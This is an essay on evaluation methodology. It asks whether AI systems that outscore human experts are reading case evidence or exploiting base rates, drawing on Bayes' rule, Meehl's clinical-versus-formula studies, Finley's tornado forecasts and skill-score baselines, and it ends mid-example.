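# Testing whether an AI system that outperforms human judges reads the evidence or relies on base rates

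## Base rates, evidence and the two ways to beat a human judge

Claims that an AI system has superhuman judgment usually rest on the system getting more cases right than human experts who judged the same cases, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether an event will happen by a certain date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual meaning of "superhuman" for language models as accuracy above the human average on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Such claims are now common. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that a Microsoft diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In forecasting, AI agents have probably matched skilled humans on one benchmark, according to an announcement that de Neufville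 (2026) discusses in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

A system can win such a comparison by using the evidence in each case better. For example, it might detect a shadow on a scan that the radiologist missed, or give a symptom closer to its proper weight. It can also win by relying on which answers are most common. If nine in ten people tested are healthy, a judge who leans heavily towards "healthy" will be right most of the time, and may well beat a careful doctor who leans too little that way. Most judges, human or machine, probably do some of both, and an accuracy figure combines the two in unknown proportions. Separating them takes further tests, and describing those tests requires a few terms.

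### What counts as evidence

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in a stated population, before anyone knows anything about the individual case. The population must be stated because the rate can vary greatly between populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of American deaths in 2000, when about 0.87% of the whole population died, but 8.2% of people aged 75 or over did. Both numbers are base rates, but we could also treat 8.2% as the result of starting from 0.87% and then learning that the person is 75 or over.

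An evaluator has to draw the line between base rates and evidence before the test begins. Here, case evidence means whatever material about the individual case the judge is claimed to read. If a company says that its system reads chest X-rays, the X-ray is case evidence and the patient's age on the referral form is not. A system that sorted patients by age alone would predict fairly well who dies within the year, without reading any X-rays. Everything else a judge could use is prior knowledge, which includes base rates, patterns in the test itself (perhaps the question writers prefer dramatic events, most of which never happen) and any crowd forecast supplied with the question.

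### Bayes' rule in odds form

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the outcome is true divided by its probability if the outcome is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds of the outcome. For a test that returns "positive" or "negative", the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the share of true cases that test positive divided by the share of false cases that test positive.

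Bayes' rule tells a judge how to combine this with the base rate, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from what the judge knew beforehand, and the posterior odds are where the judge should stand after seeing the evidence.

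The psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl give a clinical example. Suppose that 10% of brain-damaged patients show a certain sign, and 5% of other patients show it too. The likelihood ratio is 2. In a clinic where one patient in ten is brain-damaged, the prior odds are 1:9, so the posterior odds for a patient with the sign are 2:9, a probability of 18%. A clinician there who diagnoses brain damage whenever the sign appears will be wrong about four times in five, even though the sign doubles the odds of brain damage. On a ward where half the patients are brain-damaged, the same sign would justify a probability of 67%.

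People often fail to do this multiplication. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) discusses a problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who can tell the colours apart 80% of the time identifies the cab as Green. The prior odds of Green are 15:85 and the likelihood ratio is 80:20, so the posterior odds are 12:17 and the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. Across three studies, 147 people answered essentially this problem. Their median answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy and ignores the proportion of Green cabs. The typical answer still matched the witness's accuracy when experimenters changed the order of the information, the colours and the numbers. Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant.

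A program given the same witness testimony could outperform people without interpreting it any better than they do if, unlike them, it multiplied by the prior odds. It would answer 41% where people answer 80%, and over many accidents its probabilities would be much more accurate. If half of the city's cabs were Green, however, the correct answer would be 80%, which people already give, and the program would have no advantage.

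Results from word problems may not apply to experts working in their own field. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may have absorbed the base rates without calculating them. Still, simple formulas have a long record of beating experts, and neglect of base rates is one possible explanation.

### A screening example

The rest of the argument uses one invented population of 1,000 people, of whom 100 have some condition and 900 do not. An expert examines each person and answers "yes" or "no". The expert's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who get a "yes", is 70%. The expert's specificity, the share of people without it who get a "no", is 85%. That makes 70 correct "yes" answers and 765 correct "no" answers, with 30 missed cases and 135 false alarms. The expert is right 835 times in 1,000, or 83.5%.

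A system that answers "no" every time is right about the 900 healthy people and wrong about the other 100, so its accuracy is 90%. It beats the expert by six and a half points without using any of the evidence.

This system would have no practical use, but it shows a real weakness of accuracy as a measure. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, describes the same problem in screening for rare conditions, where a model that always predicts the majority outcome has high accuracy and no clinical value. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The further the base rate is from one half, the more accurate it is to always predict the more common outcome, without using any evidence.

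The expert still contributed quite a lot. A "yes" from the expert has a likelihood ratio of 70/15, or about 4.7, and raises the probability of the condition from 10% to 34%. A "no" lowers it to just under 4%. Accuracy does not reflect this contribution, because both probabilities are below one half, so the best guess for every person is still "no".

Four measures do better between them, and all of them come up again later.

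Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated judge gives many cases a 30% probability of being positive, about 30% of them turn out positive.

Discrimination means giving different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. A judge who gave each of the 1,000 people a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not discriminate at all.

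The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is written as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on the population. A judge who states the base rate for everyone scores 0.09 when one person in ten has the condition and 0.25 when half do.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

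Applied to the screening population, the measures disagree about who is best:

| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, answering "yes" (100%) or "no" (0%) | 83.5% | 0.165 | 0.775 |
| Same expert, with "yes" restated as 34% and "no" as 4% | 90% | 0.075 | 0.775 |
| System that always answers "no" (0%) | 90% | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| Judge who gives everyone 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.5 |

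(Accuracy here counts any probability below 50% as a "no".) The expert reads the cases the same way in the top two rows, but the readings are converted into probabilities differently. This change alone moves the expert from the worst Brier score in the table to the best. AUC doesn't change because the patients are still ranked in the same order.

Real systems can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked the women well by risk. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied, and it underestimated the risk of malignancy for nearly all the tumours.

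### Three claims under one name

"Superhuman judgment" can stand for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the system makes better decisions than the experts in this population. The system may use base rates to do this, and there is a good argument that using them well is part of good judgment. But the claim needs some account of how much harm each kind of error does. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues discuss a decision threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. At the same ratio in the screening example, the expert's 135 false alarms cancel out 15 of the 70 true cases found, which leaves a net gain of 55. Always answering "no" gains nothing. Always answering "yes" finds all 100 cases, but its 900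 false alarms cancel them out. The expert therefore does much better than either, despite being less accurate than always answering "no". If a false alarm did as much harm as a true detection did good, the expert's net result would be minus 65, and it would be better never to act.

A stronger claim is that the system draws more information from each case than the experts do, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that a machine has outperformed doctors. To support this claim, the system's answers would have to carry stronger likelihood ratios than the expert's 4.7 for a "yes", or separate the sick from the healthy better, and that separation would have to come from the case evidence. AUC ignores the overall base rate, but a system can still get an AUC well above 0.5 from the ages on the referral forms, because old patients are ill more often than young ones.

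Outperforming the expert at one base rate does not show that the system would do so at another. In a clinic where half of the patients have the condition, the "no" system would be 50% accurate. The expert would be 77.5% accurate if the disease looks the same there, because the expert's sensitivity and specificity would then carry over. The system is more accurate than the expert only when the base rate is below roughly 18%, and prevalence commonly differs between hospitals.

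A system that draws more information from each case than human judges do can still lose its advantage when the base rate changes. Suppose a system reads scans better than any radiologist but learned its probabilities in a population where one patient in ten was ill. In a clinic where half are ill, its probabilities will be far too low until someone corrects them. It still reads the scans better, but it may score worse than the radiologists if the scoring rule penalizes bad calibration.

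The difference matters in practice to anyone who relies on the system. A hospital that will use it on patients like those in the test may need only better decisions. A hospital with a different mix of patients also needs to know how the system performs when the base rate changes. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs information about the particular patient. A system whose answers mostly reflect the base rate gives that doctor little new information, and it can do harm if the doctor treats its answer as independent evidence. In the screening example, the 34% probability already accounts for the rarity of the condition. A doctor who lowers it again for the same reason ends up at about 5%, and may send home a patient who has a one-in-three chance of being ill.

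People who make public claims about AI seldom specify which of these they mean. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in September 2026 that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as Landi (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*. That could refer to general medical knowledge, which is largely prior knowledge, or to a closer reading of the patient's own case. The Microsoft result is more definite. It comes from a peer-reviewed study run under controlled simulation conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). A crude trick like always answering "no" could not explain it, because a diagnosis has to be picked from a very large number of possible diseases. But cases chosen for their complexity have very different base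 rates from those of a general practice, and a judge who expects rare diseases will do better on them than one who expects common ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a performance claim holds only for the set of tasks behind it, and that the party making the claim chooses the tasks. The same applies to the humans in the comparison, who in Microsoft's case were generalists and mostly see patients with common complaints.

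## What comparing clinicians with formulas showed

Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have matched or outperformed the experts in nearly every study. A clerk could work out some of the formulas by hand. The studies help us judge what outperforming experts proves, because we know exactly which facts about each case the formulas used.

### Meehl's question

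Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* established the framework for this research by separating the kind of information a judge has from the way the judge combines it. A formula can use an interviewer's subjective impression of a patient once someone records it as a number, and a psychologist can combine objective test scores by intuition. Meehl asked only about the method of combining information, which is done in the head in clinical judgment and by a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes in actuarial judgment.

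Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate Meehl's two main conditions for a fair comparison. The clinician and the formula should work from exactly the same data. The formula should also be tested on new cases, because a formula fitted to one group of patients also fits chance patterns in that group, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

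Researchers often broke the first condition, usually in the clinician's favour. In one study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted grades from two numbers, the student's rank in high school and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, against 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's, according to the extracts from Meehl's book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A lack of information cannot explain why the counsellors did no better than the clerk. If they had done better, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the interview might have been the reason.

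Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Almost all the studies tested predictions of reoffending, recovery from psychosis, or success in training, and Meehl thought it was too early for a strong generalization.

### 861 personality profiles

The best-known comparison used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that scores each patient on a set of scales. Meehl collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell the two apart from the profiles alone. He chose the task because psychologists believed the difference lay in the pattern of the scores, which a simple sum should miss. About 47% of the patients were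 psychotic, so a judge who always answered "neurotic" would have been right 53% of the time.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg analysed the results. The judges averaged 62% correct and the best reached 67%, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in a 1989 review in *Science*. Goldberg also tested many formulas. One that added three scale scores and subtracted two others was correct 70% of the time.

Goldberg had judges practice on further profiles, showing them the true diagnosis after each one, but after 4,000 practice judgments they still had not matched the formula. Feedback helped people more in some later experiments on predicting reoffending. Even when experts were given the formula and could use it as they liked, their judgments were less accurate than the formula alone.

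Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, went back to the same profiles with a different measure. The psychologists had rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg correlated the ratings with the diagnoses:

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average of the 29 statistical models of the psychologists | 0.31 |
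| All 29 psychologists' ratings pooled | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula using five scales | 0.44 |
| Best-fitting weights for all 11 scales | 0.46 |

This kind of correlation doesn't depend on how common each judge thought psychosis was. A psychologist who expected far too many psychotic patients would be less accurate, but their correlation would not fall as long as their ratings put the patients in the right order. So base rates cannot explain the formula's lead in this table. The formula did use case evidence, and although it used less than the psychologists had, it predicted the diagnoses better.

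The formula beat the average psychologist in six of the seven groups of patients. In the other group, the formula scored 0.39 and the average psychologist 0.43. In three groups at least one psychologist beat the formula, but it was not always the same person, and with 29 judges at least one is likely to do well by chance.

### How a copy can beat the original

The second row of the table shows the strangest result, which is that models of the psychologists' own ratings were usually more accurate than the psychologists. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scales that came closest to reproducing that person's ratings. He used no diagnoses, so the model could contain only what the psychologist was already doing. When he used the models to rate the patients, they were more accurate than the psychologists they came from in 86% of cases. Models built from only 86 profiles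 and tested on the other 775 were still more accurate 72% of the time.

An equation from earlier research on judgment shows how this can happen. It splits a judge's correlation with the truth, r, into two parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scales can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum can predict the judge's judgments. G measures how closely the two sums agree. C measures whether the judge's departures from the second sum tend to correct the first sum's errors.

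For the average psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. The first part comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, which add up to the 0.28 in the table, allowing for rounding. A model of the psychologist is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second part is zero. Its correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The model gains 0.07 from consistency and loses the 0.05 from the second part.

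That 0.05 is the part of the judgment that came from seeing something in the profile beyond a weighted sum. The effect may not be robust, since Dawes and colleagues, summarizing other analyses of this type, report that this part of clinical judgment has no relation to accuracy. But C was positive in six of Goldberg's seven groups. If the effect is real, the psychologists saw something in the profiles that the models could not represent, but still scored lower than the models because they were inconsistent.

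Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters based the correct answers on a complicated pattern that no weighted sum could match exactly. One trained participant's judgments reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, and a weighted-sum model of those judgments reached 0.89.

### People who could read but not combine

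In some studies, experts rated the evidence and a formula only combined their ratings. Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. They rated each slide on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen the relevant signs but lost the information when they combined those signs into an overall rating.

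Meehl's book describes a similar case. Skilled readers of interview records rated fairly complex features of each client, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same people predicted progress directly from the same records, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with each other.

Leli and Filskov (1984) tested a rule that used intelligence test results to detect progressive brain damage. On new cases the rule was right 83% of the time. Inexperienced clinicians with the same data were right 63% of the time, and experienced ones 58%.

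### The overall count

In an early tally by the psychologist William Grove, clinicians did better than formulas in 6 of 117 studies. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly equal. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. "Formula" here includes any fixed procedure, even one whose weights somebody guessed.

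Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In a separate review in 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

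A large share of the comparisons are therefore ties. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas are cheaper. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a method, but lower cost doesn't show whether the clinician or the formula gets more out of the evidence.

The eight studies in which clinicians did better than formulas have no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians usually had. Dawes and colleagues describe two medical examples, one in which a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard scoring system, and another in which doctors diagnosed patients better than a formula based on Bayes' rule. In both studies, the doctors had seen the patients and so had information that was not included in the formula. A later version of the scoring system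 was more accurate than such judgments.

### Why the formulas win

Unlike people, a formula always gives the same answer for the same case. Goldberg's models measure how much this consistency improves accuracy. Pooling many judges also cancels out much of their inconsistency, which is probably why the 29 psychologists' combined judgments reached 0.35, while their individual average was 0.28.

The pooled psychologists still fell short of the five-scale formula's 0.44. Most of that gap presumably comes from the weights they gave to the scales, since pooling cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Good weights need not be precise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave equal weight to three facts about applicants to a graduate programme: their exam scores, their grades and how selective their college had been. The combined score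 correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. Equal weights also did better than weights calculated from half the sample and tested on the other half.

Base rates also help explain the formulas' advantage where the score is the percentage correct. In 1955, Meehl and Albert Rosen worked out how strong a sign must be for predictions based on it to be right more often than always predicting the more common outcome. Clinicians who rely on weaker signs do worse than a rule that takes the base rate into account. It is hard to say how much of the formulas' record this explains, because the overall counts mix correlations with percentages correct and rare outcomes with common ones.

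Whatever the cause, beating experts can be a low bar. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where about a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated more than 0.06 with how the parolees turned out. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations reached 0.22. It clearly beat the professionals, and it accounted for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. (The interviewers might look better if the study could have followed the prisoners they kept in.)

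### The broken leg

Meehl saw that a formula must sometimes make errors that any sensible person would notice. Suppose a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula built on this record predicts a visit this Friday too. If we then learn that Glotz has just broken a leg, the probability falls to nearly zero. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

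This is the best case for clinical judgment, and it is close to what people mean when they say that a judge has really read the case. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such facts, and he returned to the problem in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* Researchers can count correct predictions to test whether clinicians improve on the formula by overriding it.

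Clinicians who overrode formulas have mostly made the results less accurate. In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In one experiment, researchers asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and told them truthfully that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

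Dawes tried something similar on colleagues at the University of Oregon, who had agreed to consider only applicants whose grades and test scores passed a cut-off. Dawes secretly added applicants who had failed it but had some special strength. The colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Each of these applicants had a counterpart above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

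A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most special facts that clinicians notice are much weaker evidence, which may be why acting on them does so little good. The evidence does not show that real broken legs are unimportant, because they are rare by definition and catching every one would improve a judge's average accuracy very little.

### How far this carries to language models

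In the clinical research, Goldberg's formula, a sum of five numbers, beat trained psychologists at a task they believed required reading patterns. Scoring higher than experts is therefore not enough to show that a system reads cases more deeply than they do. Applying this to language models takes more care, because they read free text, as clinicians do, and Goldberg's formula could not.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's comparison was "a rigged game" from the start. The argument is mathematical. Put all the cases with identical recorded data into one group, and let q be the share of that group in which the outcome occurred. A judge who sees only the recorded data has to give the whole group the same probability, p. The group's average Brier score is then

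q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. The best possible answer is therefore the rate at which the outcome occurs among cases that look the same. Recht shows that for any scoring rule that averages over cases, the best answer depends only on this rate and on the rule. Once everyone agrees to score by averages, a method that estimates rates has the advantage almost by definition.

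In the terms used earlier, q is a kind of base rate for a population narrowed by the evidence. Under this kind of scoring, reading a case well means placing it in a narrower and more informative group. The derivation gives only the best achievable score, so it does not guarantee that a real formula, built from limited and ageing data, will come closer to that score than a clinician does. Recht stresses that statistical rules become outdated as populations change. Meehl's studies showed that real formulas usually did come closer.

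The argument also has much less force for free text. No two medical records are word for word the same, so every group contains a single case and q is always 0 or 1. The "best answer" is then whatever happened, which doesn't help anyone make a prediction. A judge has to decide which earlier cases are similar and in what respects, and that decision is a large part of what we call reading. Language models may be very good at it. The old studies are not evidence either way, because their formulas used cases that people had already turned into numbers.

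Recht also questions the choice of problems. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. His findings therefore count less against an AI that does well on open-ended questions, such as Microsoft's diagnoses. A five-term sum like the one that worked for the MMPI can't explain that result, though prior knowledge might still explain much of it.

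For yes-or-no questions, the simpler explanation remains possible, and a language model's score doesn't show which parts of a long record the model used. It may have used a broken leg mentioned in the middle of a nurse's note, or it may have weighed the same few facts that a formula would use, only more consistently than the doctors did. Records also contain their writers' opinions, and a model that weighs those opinions well depends on what the writers noticed, just as Einhorn's formula depended on what the pathologists had seen.

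A language model isn't necessarily consistent, since it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Developers sometimes average several runs to deal with this. Pooling the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists raised their score from 0.28 to 0.35 without any of them reading a profile better, so a system that averages many runs has a similar advantage over doctors who each judge alone. An evaluator can test for a simpler explanation of the model's win over the experts by fitting a simple formula to a few recorded facts from the same cases and trying it on new ones. If the formula scores about as well as the language model, the model's win is not evidence of deeper reading.

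## Score what prior knowledge alone achieves

Before crediting a system with reading the evidence, an evaluator needs to list everything that counts as prior knowledge and find out how well a judge could do with that alone. The evaluator has to do this before anyone sees the system's scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick a baseline that produces the result they hope for.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates would alone. Readers at the time could seldom check this because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, researchers almost never reported the base rates.

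### Valid tests that add mistakes

A test can be positive more often for sick people than for healthy ones and still make a clinic's decisions worse. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives the example of a sign that appears in 85% of psychotic patients and 15% of other patients, in a clinic where one patient in ten is psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, relying on the sign would miss 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and mislabel 135 of the other 900, for a total of 150 mistakes. If the clinic ignored the sign and called nobody psychotic, it would make 100 mistakes.

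When an outcome is rare, acting on a positive result reduces mistakes only if the posterior odds come out above 1. Here they are 1/9 × 85/15, or about 0.63. The sign would start to help once more than 15% of the patients were psychotic. (The same calculation gives the figure of 18% for the expert in the screening example.)

Improving a test can increase the number of mistakes. Meehl imagines a new index of schizophrenia that, compared with the old one, catches 20 more of every 100 schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags only 5 more of every 100 others. In an outpatient clinic where one patient in ten is schizophrenic, the new index finds 20 more cases per 1,000 patients but adds 45 false alarms.

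Real tests can also do worse than always giving the more common answer. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, gives results for one scale of the MMPI, the personality questionnaire that Goldberg's psychologists interpreted. With a cut-off of 90, the scale caught essentially all the cases and correctly ruled out 68% of the other people. At a base rate of 45%, it classified 82% of people correctly, while always giving the more common answer was right for 55%. At a base rate of 16%, the scale classified 74% correctly and the more common answer was right for 84%. Raising the cut-off to 100 only brought the scale level with always giving the more common answer.

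Written assessments have a similar weakness. Meehl proposed the name "Barnum effect" for personality descriptions that seem accurate only because they fit almost everyone, such as the statement that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others. If an AI system writes its assessments as free text, the evaluator could ask the graders to score the same generic report for every patient, then compare its score with the system's.

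### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters encountered this problem seventy years before psychologists did. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental forecasts twice a day of whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States would favour tornadoes over the next several hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by always predicting "no tornado", without studying any weather records.

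Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, missed 23 and gave 72 false alarms. His other 2,680 forecasts correctly predicted no tornado, and they account for nearly all of his 96.6% accuracy.

The forecasts still contained a lot of information. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of forecast periods overall, but after 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others. The odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a "tornado" forecast as after a "no tornado" forecast, which is the odds ratio in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*. But because 28% is below one half, "no tornado" was still the best guess after either forecast, just as "no" was the best guess for every patient in the screening example.

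Within months, several people had proposed better measures. Gilbert's subtracts the correct tornado forecasts that Finley could have expected by luck, about two for someone who issues 100 at random. It gives Finley's forecasts a score of 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 55%, and subtracted the share of tornado-free periods in which he had given a false alarm, 3%. The result, 0.52, is the share of forecasts that would have to come from an infallible forecaster, with the rest guessed at random, to match Finley's record. Always predicting "no tornado" scores zero on both measures.

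### Skill scores

The usual way to compare a judge with a baseline is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (judge's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect judge scores 1, or 100%, a judge who matches the baseline scores zero, and one who does worse scores below zero. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the score as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. Finley made 95 mistakes where "never" would have made 51, so on this count Finley's skill was 1 − 95/51, or −86%.

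That figure treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm, and few people in Finley's districts would have agreed. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction, and show that the best naive prediction depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the base rate. If a missed tornado is more than 54 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy without any forecasts is to warn everybody every day. Finley's forecasts do better than both constant warnings and no warnings as long as a missed tornado is between about 3 and 116 times as bad as a false alarm, so Gilbert's percentages, though correct, would have been a poor reason to ignore Finley's warnings.

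Hurricane forecasters now routinely report skill, the percentage by which their errors are smaller than a baseline's. The US National Hurricane Center compares its track forecasts with a statistical model called CLIPER5, which uses past storms' behaviour and the current storm's motion but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) treat CLIPER5's errors as the "no-skill" level in *Forecast Verification Report*. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the centre's 12-hour forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 20 nautical miles on average, and their skill was 52%. Its two-day forecasts had larger errors, but their skill was 72% because CLIPER5's errors had grown even faster.

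The baseline also helps separate bad forecasting from difficult cases. The National Hurricane Center's errors in predicting storm strength rose in 2025. But according to its *Verification Report 2025 Preview*, the baseline for strength showed that the year's storms were about 50% harder to predict than average, and by that standard 2025 was one of the centre's most skilful years.

Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty poorly and that the centre should instead compare its forecasters with an average of several weather models. Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished study of 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. They conclude that the baseline is suitable, if imperfect, for a whole season and probably less useful for a single storm. A baseline is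 likewise less useful for judging the difficulty of an AI evaluation with only a few dozen cases.

A Google DeepMind model slightly outperformed the centre's forecasters up to three days ahead in the same Atlantic season. The forecasters' errors were less than half the baseline's, so the model was doing far more than repeating how storms usually move, whatever explains its lead. Comparing errors with a baseline's is much more informative than reporting a percentage of correct answers.

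### A ladder of baselines

For most AI tests there is no equivalent of CLIPER5, so the evaluator has to build baselines, starting with the crudest.

The simplest baseline assigns every case the overall base rate, or the most common answer if the test asks for answers rather than probabilities. A better one assigns each case the rate for its subgroup, such as the hospital it came from. When a test asks the same questions about many cases, a lookup can return the most common answer to each question. A simple formula can combine a few obvious variables, such as age, sex and referring department, but it is a prior-only baseline only if those variables are not part of the declared case evidence. Goldberg's five-scale formula would not qualify, because the scales were the evidence the psychologists were interpreting. An evaluator can also train a model on the cases with the evidence removed, and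 the model may find patterns that nobody thought to list.

A baseline that takes account of which question is being asked can score much higher than one that always gives the majority answer. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 123 contracts. The models had to judge whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention each of the same 17 statements. Always giving the majority answer was right 46.3% of the time. A lookup based only on which statement was being judged, without the contract's text, was right 65.9% of the time.

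| Judge | Accuracy | Skill against majority answer | Skill against lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.463 | 0% | −57% |
| Lookup on the statement | 0.659 | 36% | 0% |
| Small model before training | 0.747 | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 64% | 44% |
| Small model trained on recorded verdicts | 0.896 | 81% | 70% |

Before any special training, the small model appears to remove more than half of the error, but only about a quarter when we compare it with the lookup. All three models beat the lookup, so knowing the usual answer to each statement cannot fully explain their scores.

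Part of the nine-point gap between the trained model and GPT-5.2 may come from prior knowledge. The trained model learned from 7,191 recorded verdicts on the same 17 statements, which would have taught it the usual answers as well as how to read contracts. GPT-5.2 received no such training.

Nayakanti and colleagues tested a similar explanation for another version of the small model. After training on explanations that quoted the contracts, this version had improved from 0.747 to 0.797. They relabelled the untrained model's answers using only the pattern of its past mistakes, without consulting the contracts again. This recovered 37% of the improvement.

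Beating the lookup is consistent with reading the contracts, as Nayakanti and colleagues note, but it does not show how a model used the text or rule out that the same contracts were in its original training data. The passages GPT-5.2 cited matched those marked by human annotators no better than the untrained small model's did, although GPT-5.2 was six points more accurate.

### Two clinics

Leaving out the subgroup baseline can make a system that reads none of the evidence look skilful. Suppose the screening programme now covers two clinics with 1,000 patients each. In one clinic 10% of the patients have the condition, and in the other 50% do. A model uses only the clinic's name and assigns each patient their clinic's base rate.

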